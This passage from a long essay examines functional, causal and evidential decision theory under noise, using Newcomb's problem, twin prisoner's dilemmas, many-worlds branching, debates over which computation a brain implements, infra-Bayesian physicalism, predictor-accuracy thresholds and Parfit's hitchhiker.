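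The first term in each line is what a twin expects to receive from the other, and the second is what it expects to take for itself. A twin following FDT compares the totals of the two lines and decides to give. Noise reduces the benefit of giving from $999,000 to $799,200.

The causal theorist is nevertheless right about the noise itself. If both twins conclude that they should give, and a random failure makes one take instead, that twin is $1,000 richer and the other's choice is unaffected. It would be a mistake to regret the slip in the belief that it made the other twin less generous.

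EDT's answer is less stable because it depends on what the twin already knows about itself. If the twin thinks its probability of giving is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, learning that it has given raises the probability that the other has too to 82%, so giving is worth $820,000. Learning that it has taken lowers that probability to 18%, so taking is worth a total of $181,000, and the twin should give. But if the twin is already certain that its probability of giving is 0.9, its act is no longer evidence about the other's. Giving is then worth $900,000 and taking $901,000, so it should take.

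That last calculation treats the 0.9 as certain, which only makes sense if the twin leaves its present reasoning out of the facts that determine the probability. If the twin takes because of this argument, then its probability of giving was not really 0.9. The other twin can follow the same argument and will probably take as well, which leaves them both with about $1,000.

Unlike these twins, real people have no perfect copies, and small differences in memory or surroundings add to the effect of the noise. After an hour, two near-copies might be humming different tunes. That would matter little if both still found the same argument convincing, because only noise that affects the choice itself weakens the link between their choices.

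### Decisions in many worlds

On the many-worlds interpretation, quantum noise that could change a choice leads to branches in which the person does different things. *Freedom in the Many-Worlds Interpretation* (Stoica, 2022) gives the example of Alice, who chooses between coffee and tea. The state of the world then has a part with amplitude *a*, in which she wants and drinks coffee, and a part with amplitude *b*, in which she wants and drinks tea. If the square of *a* is 0.9, the coffee branches have 90% of the total weight.

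In many-worlds, the decision function fixes the total weight, not the number, of the branches in which each act occurs. This suits the third reading of noise particularly well. On a collapse theory, the function outputs a 0.9 probability of A, and chance then selects one act. In many-worlds, both acts occur, A in branches with 90% of the weight and B in branches with 10%, and there is no further selection. The calculation for two copies is the same as before. If their noise is independent, both choose A in branches with 81% of the weight and both choose B in branches with 1%, while each of the two mixed outcomes has 9%.

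Many people feel that choosing would be pointless if many-worlds were true, because every option would happen anyway. In *Are There Quantum Effects Coming from Outside Space-time?* (2010), the physicist Nicolas Gisin objects that all possibilities in many-worlds exist together "on equal footing", which leaves no room for free will. He considers his experience of free will certain enough to refute the interpretation. In *The Multiverse Pandemic* (2022), he repeats the objection and compares belief in many worlds to an infection.

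The experience of choosing cannot settle this because, as Stoica points out, nothing suggests that people in a many-worlds universe would experience choosing differently. The possibilities can also have enormously different weights. Stoica denies that every option has to occur, because only branches that could have developed from the initial state exist. If Alice wants coffee and does not want tea, then *b* is zero and no version of her drinks tea.

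An amplitude of exactly zero is an idealisation. In a warm brain full of molecular noise, an extremely improbable chain of failures could presumably lead even a devoted coffee drinker to order tea. Stoica also describes a weaker condition, "effective determinism", in which decision-making is shielded from microscopic randomness well enough to be deterministic for all practical purposes. Then *b* is tiny but not zero, and the contrary branches have almost no weight.

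He also proposes, more speculatively, that Alice's choice might determine details of the universe's initial state that had been unspecified until then. He acknowledges that accounts of free will like this need assumptions beyond physics. The computational model doesn't need those assumptions because it doesn't require Alice to be free of prior causes.

Alice has reason to deliberate even if the weights follow inevitably from the past, because they depend on her deliberation. If both noisy twins conclude that they should give, the branches in which both become millionaires have a weight of 81%. If both conclude that they should take, those branches have a weight of 1%. Deliberation matters for the same reason in a deterministic world with only one history.

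A good choice in one branch also does not force another version of the person to make a bad one in another branch. Decisions do not cause branching, which comes from decoherence and happens constantly in rocks as well as in brains. In each branch, a person with much the same reasons does what seems best to her, so most of these people do the same thing.

The physicist Sean Carroll similarly argues in Literary Hub's *If You Existed in Multiple Universes, How Would You Act*, an extract from his 2019 book on many-worlds, that people should plan exactly as if they lived in a single world with random events that obey the Born rule. Suppose a philanthropist offers you $1,000,000 if an electron's spin is up, but you must pay $1 if it is down, and the two outcomes have equal weight. You should accept, even though one of your future selves is certain to lose a dollar. If you have already seen that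 the spin is down, the fact that a version of you in another branch is getting a million gives you no reason to pay a dollar. That version is now a different person, and nothing you do can affect her.

Carroll argues that the weights should guide a choice even if every branch is equally real. He says that a person who does not know which branch she is in should set her confidence by the weights. He also argues that energy is conserved only if physicists multiply the energy of each branch by its weight, and he thinks it makes sense to treat the value of outcomes the same way. This is more an appeal to consistency than a proof. Some philosophers add that there is no agreed justification for letting probabilities guide choices in a single world either, so many-worlds is no worse in this respect.

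Carroll does find one kind of case in which the interpretation could change what someone should do. Imagine an experiment that will make everybody either much happier or slightly happier, with equal probability, and a person whose only moral concern is that everyone fares equally well. If there is one world, she has no objection, because everyone in it will get the same benefit. In many-worlds, people in one branch will be much better off than people in the other, so she might oppose the experiment. Carroll doesn't think inequality between branches should matter much.

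## Which computation is a person running?

The calculations about noisy copies assumed that each person has a particular decision function, which noise can affect. Some philosophers deny that the physical facts about a brain could single out one function. If they are right, FDT gives no definite advice, because applying it means imagining a different output from a function that nothing in the world identifies.

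### Rocks, walls and programs

Hilary Putnam made an argument of this kind in *Representation and Reality* (1988). He described a simple machine that alternates between two states for seven minutes: A, B, A, B, A, B, A. A rock's molecules never return to exactly the same arrangement, so over the same seven minutes the rock passes through seven different physical states, numbered 1 to 7. If we label states 1, 3, 5 and 7 "A" and the others "B", the rock goes through the machine's sequence. The same method works for other machines of this type, and Putnam concluded that every ordinary object implements all of them. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matched the program's structure.

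On this view, a wall runs every function, including a player's decision function. It would then be useless to ask how good the world would be if her computation gave a certain output wherever it runs.

David Chalmers replied in a 1996 paper, *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, that Putnam's labels describe only what the rock happened to do, while a program also specifies what would happen in other circumstances. A calculator running a multiplication program that shows the right answer for 678 × 987 would also have shown the right answer for 679 × 987 if someone had entered that instead. Chalmers saw that this condition is not enough, because a rock with a clock and a dial inside it could meet it for any program that takes no inputs. He therefore also required that the separate parts of a program's state correspond to separate parts of the object, and that these parts affect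 one another as the program specifies. He accepted that one object can run several programs at once, but denied that it runs every program.

This reply rules out the wall, because a woman facing Newcomb's problem would choose differently if box B could hold only $10, and nothing in the wall would change in a corresponding way. But the reply depends on what a system *would* do, and for a noisy brain there may be only a probability of each choice.

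### Ninety times in a hundred

Suppose the woman faces Newcomb's problem 100 times, with no memory of earlier rounds, and one-boxes 90 times. Three accounts fit her record. She may be running a one-boxing function that sometimes malfunctions, or a function that takes the noise as an input. She may also be running a mixture of two functions, one that one-boxes and one that two-boxes, with something in her brain selecting the two-boxing function one time in ten.

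If the rounds are independent, each account gives her exact sequence of choices the same probability, 0.9⁹⁰ × 0.1¹⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻¹⁵. A longer record would not distinguish the accounts. Chalmers's extra circumstances would not either, because all three accounts can also give the same probabilities for what she would do in those. Saul Kripke made the related point in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) that people who are adding numbers are disposed to make some mistakes, so a list of everything they would say is not enough to identify the function they mean to follow.

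Some versions of these accounts make different predictions. If a mood selects the woman's function each morning and lasts all day, she will always give the same answer twice on one day, and a copy made after the mood has set in would always match her. If her errors are independent, her two answers will differ 18% of the time, and the copy would match her 82% of the time. But if her brain selects a function afresh for each choice, these differences disappear, and we need some other reason to prefer one account.

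A calculator that gives a wrong product has made an error because its makers designed it to multiply. Nobody designed the brain. Natural selection gives organs something like a purpose, as it gave the heart the purpose of pumping blood, but it is doubtful that it gave people one as specific as following a particular decision theory. Schwarz (2018) points out in *On Functional Decision Theory* that selfish twins who follow FDT cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, but so do twins who follow CDT and care as much about each other as about themselves. Evolution could have favoured cooperation in either way, so we could know that it favoured cooperation without knowing which function it produced.

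We could also ask the woman for her reasons. If she says that she meant to take only box B and her hand slipped, she made an error. If she says that the money was already in the boxes, so she might as well take both, then two-boxing was the conclusion of her reasoning, even if a random event brought that argument to mind. This test suits FDT because the theory advises someone who is reasoning about what to do. However, the test can give the wrong answer, since people can be wrong about why they acted.

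A third option is to choose the simplest description that predicts well. A plain list of 100 yes-or-no choices takes 100 bits to store. Someone who knows that the woman one-boxes 90% of the time can compress the list to about 47 bits. All three accounts allow the same compression, so they differ only in how long they take to state, which depends on the language we use. Simplicity is more useful when there is a pattern to find. If all ten two-boxings came just after she had read an article defending CDT, a function that took her reading into account would predict every choice. It would be the better description as long as it took fewer than 47 extra bits to state. We can therefore use simplicity to discover that apparent noise was part of the function, but not to decide whether the remaining noise is a mistake.

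### Do two calculators run the same algorithm?

FDT's recommendations also depend on which other systems compute the same function as a person's brain. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) argues that there is no objective fact about this. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours would not. If the sign means what it means to us, the calculator works out the answer and then outputs its negative. If the sign marks positive numbers in that country, the calculator runs the same algorithm as ours. The physical process is the same in both cases. MacAskill concludes that whether a predictor's simulation runs the player's algorithm also depends on an arbitrary interpretation of its outputs, so FDT recommends one-boxing on one interpretation and two-boxing on another.

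One reader replied that the two calculators are isomorphic, meaning a fixed translation turns one's outputs into the other's. A simulation that answers "une boîte" is still a simulation of someone who says "one box".

We can strengthen this reply by considering how the predictor uses the output. Suppose Andy's simulation prints "two-box" whenever he would one-box, and "one-box" whenever he would two-box. If the predictor knows this and fills box B when she sees "two-box", one-boxers will find the million. If she doesn't know and fills box B when she sees "one-box", one-boxers will find it empty, and Andy should take both boxes. In each case, Andy needs to know which output leads to a full box, but nobody has to decide what the printed words mean.

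MacAskill's other example is harder to answer. He notes that most accounts of physical computation allow one object to run many algorithms at once. Some process in the US economy might happen to have the same structure as the player's decision function. She would then have to imagine a different economy whenever she imagined that function giving a different output, and the economic gains or losses could affect which boxes she should take.

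Abram Demski, who works on theories like FDT, agreed in his comments on MacAskill's critique that a successful account must not have this consequence, but he could fully define the theory only in toy models. He added that other questions, such as whether an organism is suffering, also require him to know which computations are running, which extends the problem beyond decision theory without solving it.

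Chalmers's conditions help more. They require the economy to be set up to respond as the player would if the prize shrank or the predictor turned out to be a fraud, which would be an extraordinary coincidence. To carry out the same computation in Yudkowsky's sense, and not just the same algorithm, the economy would also need the same inputs as the player.

Many realistic predictors do not run anything like the player's algorithm. MacAskill's example is a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. He thinks FDT would then recommend two-boxing, although nobody can be sure without an account of subjunctive dependence. Demski suggests that the dependence might be partial. Perhaps a tenth of Scots grew up with a fairy tale that affects how they approach the problem. If a Scottish player imagines reasoning differently, she should perhaps imagine that tenth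 choosing differently too, though this might not change the forecast.

### Supposing that a function had a different output

Even if we knew which function a person computes, FDT would still require us to work out what would follow if the function gave an output that it logically cannot give. Schwarz, who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, objects that nobody has a good model of such suppositions. Mathematicians suppose falsehoods, such as that there is a largest prime, in order to derive a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. If we reason that way about a function that outputs "one-box", supposing that it outputs "two-box" implies that box B is empty, that it holds a million dollars, and that it contains a round square.

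It is also unclear what else should stay the same. Suppose a woman's function outputs two-boxing in Newcomb's problem and refusal when she is blackmailed. When she imagines that it outputs one-boxing instead, may she assume that it still outputs refusal in the blackmail case? If not, the theory could recommend an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

Schwarz wonders why the theory does not use a more ordinary supposition, such as "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem". This supposition is possible, since such agents could exist. His suggestion suits noisy brains well. Which function the woman's brain computes is a fact about her brain, so her probability of one-boxing could be 0.1 instead of 0.9 without violating any law of arithmetic.

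But she cannot tell from this supposition what else would be different. The essay *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) describes a predictor who looks only for a gene that correlates with how people choose. If a player learned that she was the kind of agent who one-boxes, she would expect to have the gene that leads the predictor to fill box B. FDT is not supposed to treat this as grounds for one-boxing, for the same reason that it recommends chewing the gum.

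A defender might answer that the person deciding whether to smoke should consider only how other *algorithms* would differ, which excludes genes. The essay responds with an algorithm that checks for a bodily lesion and, if it finds one, damages the person's health and makes her more likely to smoke. Her choice then correlates with the algorithm's output, but abstaining still would not help her. The essay concludes that FDT needs a measure of similarity between algorithms that does not depend on how well their outputs correlate or on irrelevant resemblances, such as a shared sense of humour. It argues that there is no prospect of finding one, and that FDT gives no recommendation unless the predictor runs an exact simulation.

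Readers who defended FDT gave an example of two different programs that are provably linked. Two twins face a prisoner's dilemma, one in a red room and one in a blue room. Their programs are written in languages that are identical except that capital and small letters are swapped. Each twin can prove that translating a program from one language to the other never changes what it does, and can see that the reasoning still works if "red" and "blue" are swapped throughout. So if one cooperates, the other must too, and the argument for this uses logic rather than correlation.

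The defenders also said that CDT has a similar gap, because nobody has fully explained what it means to intervene on a cause. The essay had already rejected this comparison, arguing that CDT never requires anyone to imagine false mathematics.

The twins example shows that FDT can give a definite answer without an exact simulation. But the proof works because both programs are known and the translation between them is perfect. No such translation exists between two brothers' brains, and noise would make it impossible to prove that the brothers will act alike. For people, we can expect at most a probable connection, and the essay is right that FDT's defenders have no general method for calculating it. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves list this as an open problem, so the remaining disagreement is largely about how much it damages the theory.

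### An attempt to define what a universe computes

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel try to define which computations a universe runs. Their basic idea is that a universe runs a computation if something in the physical world depends on the result. Marcus Ogren illustrates this with 7 × 9 in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025). He starts by treating every conceivable answer as possible, including wrong ones such as 16 and 42, then crosses off those that do not fit a complete history of the physical world. If someone has entered 7 × 9 into a working calculator, or laid out 63 objects in 7 rows of 9, only 63 will remain, and the universe has run the computation. If 16 and 42 both remain, nothing in the world depends on the answer.

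The procedure requires uncertainty about mathematics. Someone who was sure that the answer is 63 would have no wrong answers to rule out and have to count the computation as running everywhere. Kosoy and Appel therefore represent beliefs as sets of probability distributions, which allow a person to be unsure of an answer without assigning it a definite probability.

The central mathematical operation is the bridge transform. It takes a joint belief about the results of computations and the state of the physical world, and yields a belief about which computations are running. In the simplest case, a program outputs either 0 or 1, and each output leads to a different probability distribution over physical events. Let *d* be the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Kosoy and Appel proved that the probability that the program is *not* running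 is at most 1 − *d*.

For the noisy woman, whose conclusion shifts her probability of one-boxing between 0.1 and 0.9, *d* is 0.8. Judging by her act alone, the probability that her decision function is not running is therefore at most 20%. Statistically, she behaves like someone who follows her conclusion 80% of the time and otherwise tosses a fair coin, since 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9. The calculation measures how much her act depends on her reasoning, without classifying any of her choices as mistakes.

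The definition also seems to deal with the foreign calculator. Kosoy and Appel proved that if one computation's result follows from the results of others, we can leave that computation out and derive its result afterwards without changing the answer. A number and its negative determine each other, so a calculator that runs one computation also runs the other, and we don't have to choose between them.

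However, the bridge transform can establish that a computation is running but never that one is not, because some finer detail of the world might depend on that computation. It therefore cannot show that Searle's wall is not running WordStar. An agent that uses the framework also can never prefer that fewer computations run, so a selfish one must regard its own death as the worst possible outcome and extra copies of itself as never harmful. Kosoy and Appel found this odd, since people can imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. In a review of the original post about a year later, Kosoy called this the strongest objection and reported little progress on the open problems.

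Ogren removes the restriction by keeping, roughly, only the beliefs under which no more computations run than necessary. Kosoy and Appel had considered a fix of this type and warned that it would give up a guarantee their version provides, which is that a more detailed description of the world can reveal additional computations but never remove any.

*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2024) applies the original definition to a toy quantum world. An agent with a memory tape repeatedly observes its environment and acts, and the quantum state never collapses. Every possible measurement on the whole system follows the Born rule, but the model includes no assumption about the joint distribution of results from different measurements. The aim is to find out which versions of the agent, each with its own record of observations, the universe runs.

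An example with a single two-state quantum system shows that the probability of a record not being realised can differ from the one textbook quantum mechanics gives. More than one version of the agent can also run, so the picture resembles many-worlds, although Kosoy says in a comment that only some of the branches run.

The paper does prove a looser agreement. If a set of records is very improbable under the Born rule, the highest probability the framework allows for none of them being realised is close to 1. If the set is almost certain to occur, that highest probability is close to 0. The paper also proves a similar result about choices. If the agent can always get from any situation to any other, the best results it can achieve agree with the textbook ones in the long run, but they may not if its first observation has permanent consequences. Kosoy considers this a milestone but says someone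 needs to recheck it for the revised framework.

None of this identifies the function a human brain computes. The toy model starts with the agent's rule for acting and separates the agent from its environment by hand. It allows only deterministic rules, so if the agent decides by a quantum coin, the coin counts as part of the environment and its noise is an input. Anyone who applied the model to a brain would still have to decide which molecules belong to the decision rule and which to its surroundings. The paper says a fuller theory should derive this boundary from an account of how the agent arises in its universe, which nobody had yet formalised.

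### How much of the difficulty is quantum?

Most of these problems would remain in a deterministic world. Putnam's machine and MacAskill's calculators are deterministic, and Schwarz's objection concerns the logic of false mathematical statements. The woman's 90 choices out of 100 could also come from classical thermal noise or a slightly faulty computer chip.

Quantum indeterminacy adds a narrower problem. Two functions can output the same probabilities but use the random draw differently. In a deterministic world, there is a fact about what the woman would have done with the same noise and a larger prize, and that fact could determine which function she is running. Under Bohmian mechanics, the fact exists, but nobody could discover it. Under a collapse theory, it may not exist, because nothing before the random event settles how the event would have turned out with a larger prize.

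This loss matters less to Newcomb's problem than to the philosophy of computation. A predictor who cannot know the draw in advance would make the same forecast whichever of the two functions the woman was running. On either view, an observer could also still trace the event's effects and see whether it changed the woman's reasoning or only the movement of her hand.

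## How accurate must a prediction be to affect what one should choose?

Soares and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein claim in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020) that people who follow FDT do better than followers of CDT and EDT when they face accurate predictors. If people's decisions are noisy, a predictor will make mistakes. How accurate it must be to affect what one should choose depends on the payoffs, the source of the mistakes, and the decision theory one accepts.

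### The break-even point

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right with probability p, whichever choice the player makes. A player who one-boxes can expect p × $1,000,000. A player who two-boxes gets $1,001,000 if the predictor is wrong and $1,000 if he is right, so she can expect:

(1 − p) × $1,001,000 + p × $1,000 = $1,001,000 − p × $1,000,000

One-boxing is worth more than two-boxing if the forecaster's accuracy, p, is above 0.5005. The brain scanners predicted button presses with about 60% accuracy. If a forecaster predicted choices of boxes equally well, one-boxing would be worth $600,000 on average and two-boxing $401,000.

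The threshold is low because box B can hold a thousand times as much as box A. If box A holds r and box B may hold R, the predictor's accuracy p must exceed (1 + r/R)/2. If box B could still hold $1,000,000 but box A held $100,000, the predictor would have to be right more than 55% of the time, and with $900,000 in box A, more than 95%.

A single accuracy figure can mislead when the predictor is better at spotting one choice than the other. Suppose 99% of players one-box, and a predictor fills box B for everybody. He is right 99% of the time, but the box is full whatever the player does, so two-boxing earns her another $1,000. The better choice depends on the difference between q₁, the chance that the box is full if she one-boxes, and q₂, the chance that it is full if she two-boxes. One-boxing is worth q₁ × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth q₂ × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so one-boxing is better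 if q₁ − q₂ is more than 0.001.

A prisoner's dilemma can require much greater accuracy. Suppose two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. If m is the chance that the other player makes the same choice, a player can expect 3m points from cooperating and m + 5(1 − m), or 5 − 4m, from defecting. Cooperating is better only if m exceeds 5/7, or about 71%.

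The temptation to defect is large here compared with the benefit of cooperating. In the twins' dilemma with prizes of $1,000,000 and $1,000, the threshold is again 0.5005. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the philosopher David Lewis with showing in 1979 that the twins' dilemma has the same structure as Newcomb's problem.

### Why accuracy makes no difference under causal decision theory

Under CDT, the expected payoff of two-boxing is $1,000 higher than that of one-boxing, whatever the chance q that box B is full, because neither act can affect q. The predictor's accuracy does not appear in the calculation, so the thresholds matter only to someone who accepts EDT, TDT or FDT.

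Accuracy can matter to a causal theorist before the predictor acts. Yudkowsky imagines people who can make resolutions they cannot then break. If a causal theorist with this ability resolved to one-box before the predictor examined her, he would fill the box if he detected the resolution, so CDT recommends making it if he is likely enough to do so. Once the box was closed, she would wish she could take both boxes. In the chewing-gum problem, she would have no reason to resolve to give up gum, since that could not change her genes.

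A causal theorist who has made no resolution still has to estimate q carefully. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, the predictor has filled box B in 63 of 100 earlier games, and the player has a third button that takes both boxes and bets $100 that box B is full. The bet pays $500 if it is. If she sets q at 63%, she expects to gain 0.63 × $500 − $100, or $215, from the bet. But a good predictor leaves box B empty for people who take both boxes, so she will almost certainly lose the $100. To avoid this, she has to work out what she will do before she estimates q.

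*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a 2026 online essay, goes further and claims that followers of CDT cannot believe in reliable predictors of themselves. In its example, a predictor makes a forecast before the player chooses, repeats the same calculation afterwards, and then looks at what the player did. According to the essay, a player who follows CDT expects the two forecasts to match each other but cannot expect them to match her choice.

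This seems overstated. She can study the predictor's record and conclude that his forecast will probably match whatever she does. But under causal decision theory, she cannot suppose that the forecast would have been different if she had chosen the other act.

### Errors in the forecast and errors in the act

Yudkowsky arrived at his arrow from Andy's computation to an imperfect forecast by ruling out the alternatives. The two calculations can share one node if the predictor uses a shortcut that provably gives Andy's answer, as Gauss's shortcut gave the teacher's total, but they need separate nodes if the shortcut is only usually right. If those nodes were unconnected, they would be independent, and someone who saw Andy take only box B could infer nothing about its contents.

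Yudkowsky treats the forecast as an ordinary physical event, because an observer could examine the predictor and discover whether its approximation has gone wrong.

Andy may also doubt whether the predictor's method follows his reasoning at all. Yudkowsky represents this with a kind of switch in the diagram. In one position, the forecast matches Andy's computation, and in the other it comes from something unrelated. He says Andy should still one-box if there is a "significant probability" of a match. If the forecast matches with probability g, and box B otherwise has some fixed chance of being full, then q₁ − q₂ equals g. With the usual prizes, g therefore needs to exceed only one in a thousand.

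Noise can also make a player act against her own conclusion. Two hypothetical predictors, Victor and Omar, are each right about people's acts 90% of the time. Victor reads every player's disposition perfectly, but one time in ten noise makes a player do the opposite of what she was disposed to do. Omar misreads the disposition one time in ten, but his players always act as they are disposed to.

| | Victor (noise in the act) | Omar (errors in the reading) |
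|---|---|---|
| Average for a one-boxing disposition | $1,000,100 | $900,000 |
| Average for a two-boxing disposition | $900 | $101,000 |
| Advantage of the one-boxing disposition | $999,200 | $799,000 |

With Victor, a player disposed to one-box always finds the million in box B. Nine times in ten she takes only that box, and one time in ten she slips and takes the other $1,000 as well. A player disposed to two-box always finds box B empty, and one time in ten she slips, takes only box B and leaves with nothing. Victor fills the box or leaves it empty before any slip happens, so a slip affects only the $1,000, whereas Omar's errors determine who gets the million.

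Even much heavier noise would hardly change this. If Victor's players slipped 49.99% of the time, he would be right about their acts 50.01% of the time, which is below the threshold of 50.05%. But a one-boxing disposition would still earn about $1,000,500 on average, and a two-boxing one about $500.

EDT can miss this difference because it evaluates acts. A player who thinks she is equally likely to have either disposition will calculate that one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000, whether she faces Victor or Omar. Under FDT, she compares the possible conclusions of her reasoning, so she uses the averages in the table.

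In the prisoner's dilemma, the two approaches can lead to opposite choices. Suppose two players share the same reasoning, and each independently acts on its conclusion 70% of the time. They make the same choice only 58% of the time, well below the 5/7 threshold. Someone who follows EDT and does not know what the reasoning will conclude values cooperating at 3 × 0.58 = 1.74 points and defecting at 5 − 4 × 0.58 = 2.68, so she will defect.

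But if the shared reasoning favours cooperating, each player averages 2.61 points, compared with 1.81 if it favours defecting. With these payoffs, both players do better by concluding that they should cooperate, as long as each acts on the conclusion more than half the time. Under FDT, the 5/7 threshold applies when the players may reach different conclusions, just as it does when Omar misreads a player.

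Noise is harmless in Victor's case only because it comes after the player has decided. Suppose he examines her at 7 a.m., and at 7:30 a random event in her brain brings to mind an argument that changes her conclusion. He has then filled the box based on a conclusion she no longer holds, and she is in the same position as a player whom Omar misread. Quantum events therefore make predictors more like Omar if they affect choices mainly by changing which thoughts occur to people, but predictors can remain like Victor if those events mainly cause slips in carrying out a decision.

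### What the predictor knows that the player does not

What a player can infer about the box's contents from her choice also depends on what she already knows about herself. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, divides a player, Alice, into a part that forms beliefs and a part that makes decisions, and the first has only imperfect knowledge of the second. The predictor uses his data to calculate a probability ω that Alice will one-box, then tosses a weighted coin so that he fills box B with probability ω.

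Let a be Alice's own probability that she will one-box, and let σ² be the variance of ω in her eyes, which measures how far she expects the predictor's probability to be from her own. Hoang assumes that the predictor knows everything Alice knows and starts from the same background probabilities. The chances that box B is full are then:

- If she one-boxes: q₁ = a + σ²/a
- If she two-boxes: q₂ = a − σ²/(1 − a)

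The difference is σ²/(a(1 − a)), and one-boxing is at least as good if this is no smaller than r/R, or 0.001 with the usual prizes. The denominator is the variance of the choice itself, given what Alice knows. The fraction therefore measures how much of her uncertainty about her own choice the predictor has removed. The results are as follows if Alice starts at 50%:

| What the predictor's probability might be | q₁ − q₂ | Better choice |
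|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0 | Two-box |
| 49% or 51% | 0.0004 | Two-box |
| 40% or 60% | 0.04 | One-box |
| 10% or 90% | 0.64 | One-box |
| 0% or 100% | 1 | One-box |

In the top row, the predictor knows no more than Alice does, so she learns nothing new about the box from her choice. Giving him more data can never reduce the difference, but noise can limit it. If Alice acts against her disposition at random 10% of the time, the predictor can at best assign a probability of 10% or 90% to her one-boxing. The chance that the box is full if she one-boxes is then 82%. This is also the chance that a noisy copy of her would one-box, because the weighted coin adds independent noise just as the copy's brain would.

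Hoang expects the same pattern in the more realistic case where Alice and the predictor each know things the other does not, but does not prove it. The calculation also gives an evidential theorist's answer. A predictor who had learned Alice's genes would count as much as one who had followed her reasoning, provided the two data sets were equally informative, whereas under FDT they may not count equally.

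### Predictors who rely on signs

A predictor can be accurate without modelling the player's reasoning. Besides the nationality example, MacAskill suggests in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that the predictor might paint the transparent box green because he knows that green is the player's favourite colour and that she will find it hard to leave the box behind. MacAskill objects that if FDT recommends two-boxing in such cases, it fails to capture the appeal of one-boxing, which never depended on how the predictor works. Demski replies in his comments on the critique that defenders of FDT need not want to one-box whenever doing so is evidence about what is in the opaque box, and that it is not clear that one should when the predictor's methods are this weak.

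MacAskill then argues that there is no sharp line between a sign and a model, so FDT's advice must change abruptly at some point for no good reason. He imagines a physical condition, like the gene in the gum example, that makes people tend to one-box and also causes money to appear in box B. With no predictor involved, FDT recommends two-boxing. He then changes the case so that the condition works through another agent, who checks whether it will make the player one-box and, if so, puts the money in the box. A defender of FDT would presumably recommend one-boxing in this case, although the correlation between one-boxing and the money has not changed.

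The agent could also be so simple that she barely understands what she is doing. Or the condition could gradually become more complicated until it amounted to a predictor. At some point, a tiny physical change would reverse FDT's advice.

A defender of FDT can deny that adding the agent makes a difference. If the agent only checks for the condition, her forecast would have been the same even if the player's reasoning had ended differently, so FDT recommends two-boxing with or without her. But this reply doesn't help with the gradual series, which ends with a predictor who does follow the player's reasoning.

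Demski replies that sharp switches are normal in decision theory. If one act is worth 0.999 and another is worth 1, a small change in the values can change which act the theory recommends. CDT's advice can also switch after a small change in the bias of a coin that determines which of two causal arrangements a person is in.

In Demski's examples, though, the two acts are almost equally good at the point where the advice switches, so a person who slightly misjudges that point loses almost nothing. But if subjunctive dependence were all or nothing, the advantage of one-boxing in MacAskill's series would jump from −$1,000 to $799,000 in a single step, given a 90% predictor.

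The reply works if dependence comes in degrees. Suppose only a share d of the predictor's ability to tell one-boxers from two-boxers depends on the player's reasoning. For a predictor who is right 90% of the time, q₁ − q₂ is 0.8, so the advantage of one-boxing under FDT is d × $800,000 − $1,000. This advantage rises smoothly with d and passes zero at d = 0.00125. FDT's recommendation still switches from two-boxing to one-boxing there, but the expected payoffs of the two choices are nearly equal around that point.

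Demski suggests that a tenth of Scots might share part of a Scottish player's reasoning, which would be a dependence of this sort. How much it matters would depend on the predictor's rule. If he fills box B with a probability equal to the share of Scots who one-box, changing the choices of a tenth of Scots moves that probability by 0.1, a hundred times the minimum. If he fills it for every Scot as long as most Scots one-box, he still fills it when the share falls from 80% to 70%. Nobody has a general way to calculate d, so this only outlines how FDT could avoid the jump.

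*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* accepts the jumps instead. In its version of FDT, a person starts with CDT's recommendation and looks for processes elsewhere that she has good reason to think mirror her own decision-making. She departs from CDT only if she can gain by using such a match, so the advice changes wherever a usable match appears or disappears. She would two-box against a predictor who relies on nationality, and usually against a perceptive human. Against a predictor who simulates her, she would one-box. If she became clever enough to tell whether she was inside the simulation, she would one-box there and two-box in reality, collecting $1,001,000.

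The verdict on the perceptive human is hard to reconcile with the essay's method of weighting each possible match by the probability that it is real. By one-boxing, the player gives up a thousand dollars for a chance at a million, so a slightly more than one in a thousand chance that the predictor is responding to her reasoning should be enough for her to one-box.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

In a puzzle that comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man is dying in the desert when a driver stops. She will take him to the city only if she believes that he will pay her $1,000 once they arrive, and she has no way to make him pay. She judges his intentions from his face and manner. Suppose he values his life at $1,000,000, and that her judgement is right with probability p whether he is someone who would pay or not. The expected values of the two dispositions are:

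- Would pay: p × $999,000
- Would not pay: (1 − p) × $1,000,000

Suppose a ride is worth $1,000,000 to a stranded hitchhiker, and a driver will give it only if she predicts that he will pay her $1,000 afterwards. Being someone who would pay has the higher expected value if her predictions are right more than about 50.025% of the time. At 51% accuracy, being someone who would pay is worth $509,490 on average, compared with $490,000 for being someone who would not. If she asks for $500,000 instead, she must be right more than two-thirds of the time for being someone who would pay to be better.

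Unlike Newcomb's player, the hitchhiker knows what the prediction was before he acts. Once he is in the city, not paying can't undo the rescue, and paying gives him no new evidence about whether he was rescued. Under both CDT and EDT, he should therefore keep the money, however accurate the driver was. Under FDT, he should pay, because the driver's judgement depended on the decision that the hitchhiker's reasoning would lead to on arrival.

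In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz takes the opposite view of a similar puzzle, a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. He thinks the player should take both boxes and that taking only one is irrational, even though most people who take one leave with a million dollars. MacAskill proposes judging acts and people separately, each by what they cause. It can then be best to be the sort of person who would pay, even though keeping the money is the better act. On that view, the driver's accuracy affects what sort of person the hitchhiker should hope to be, but not what the hitchhiker should do in the city.

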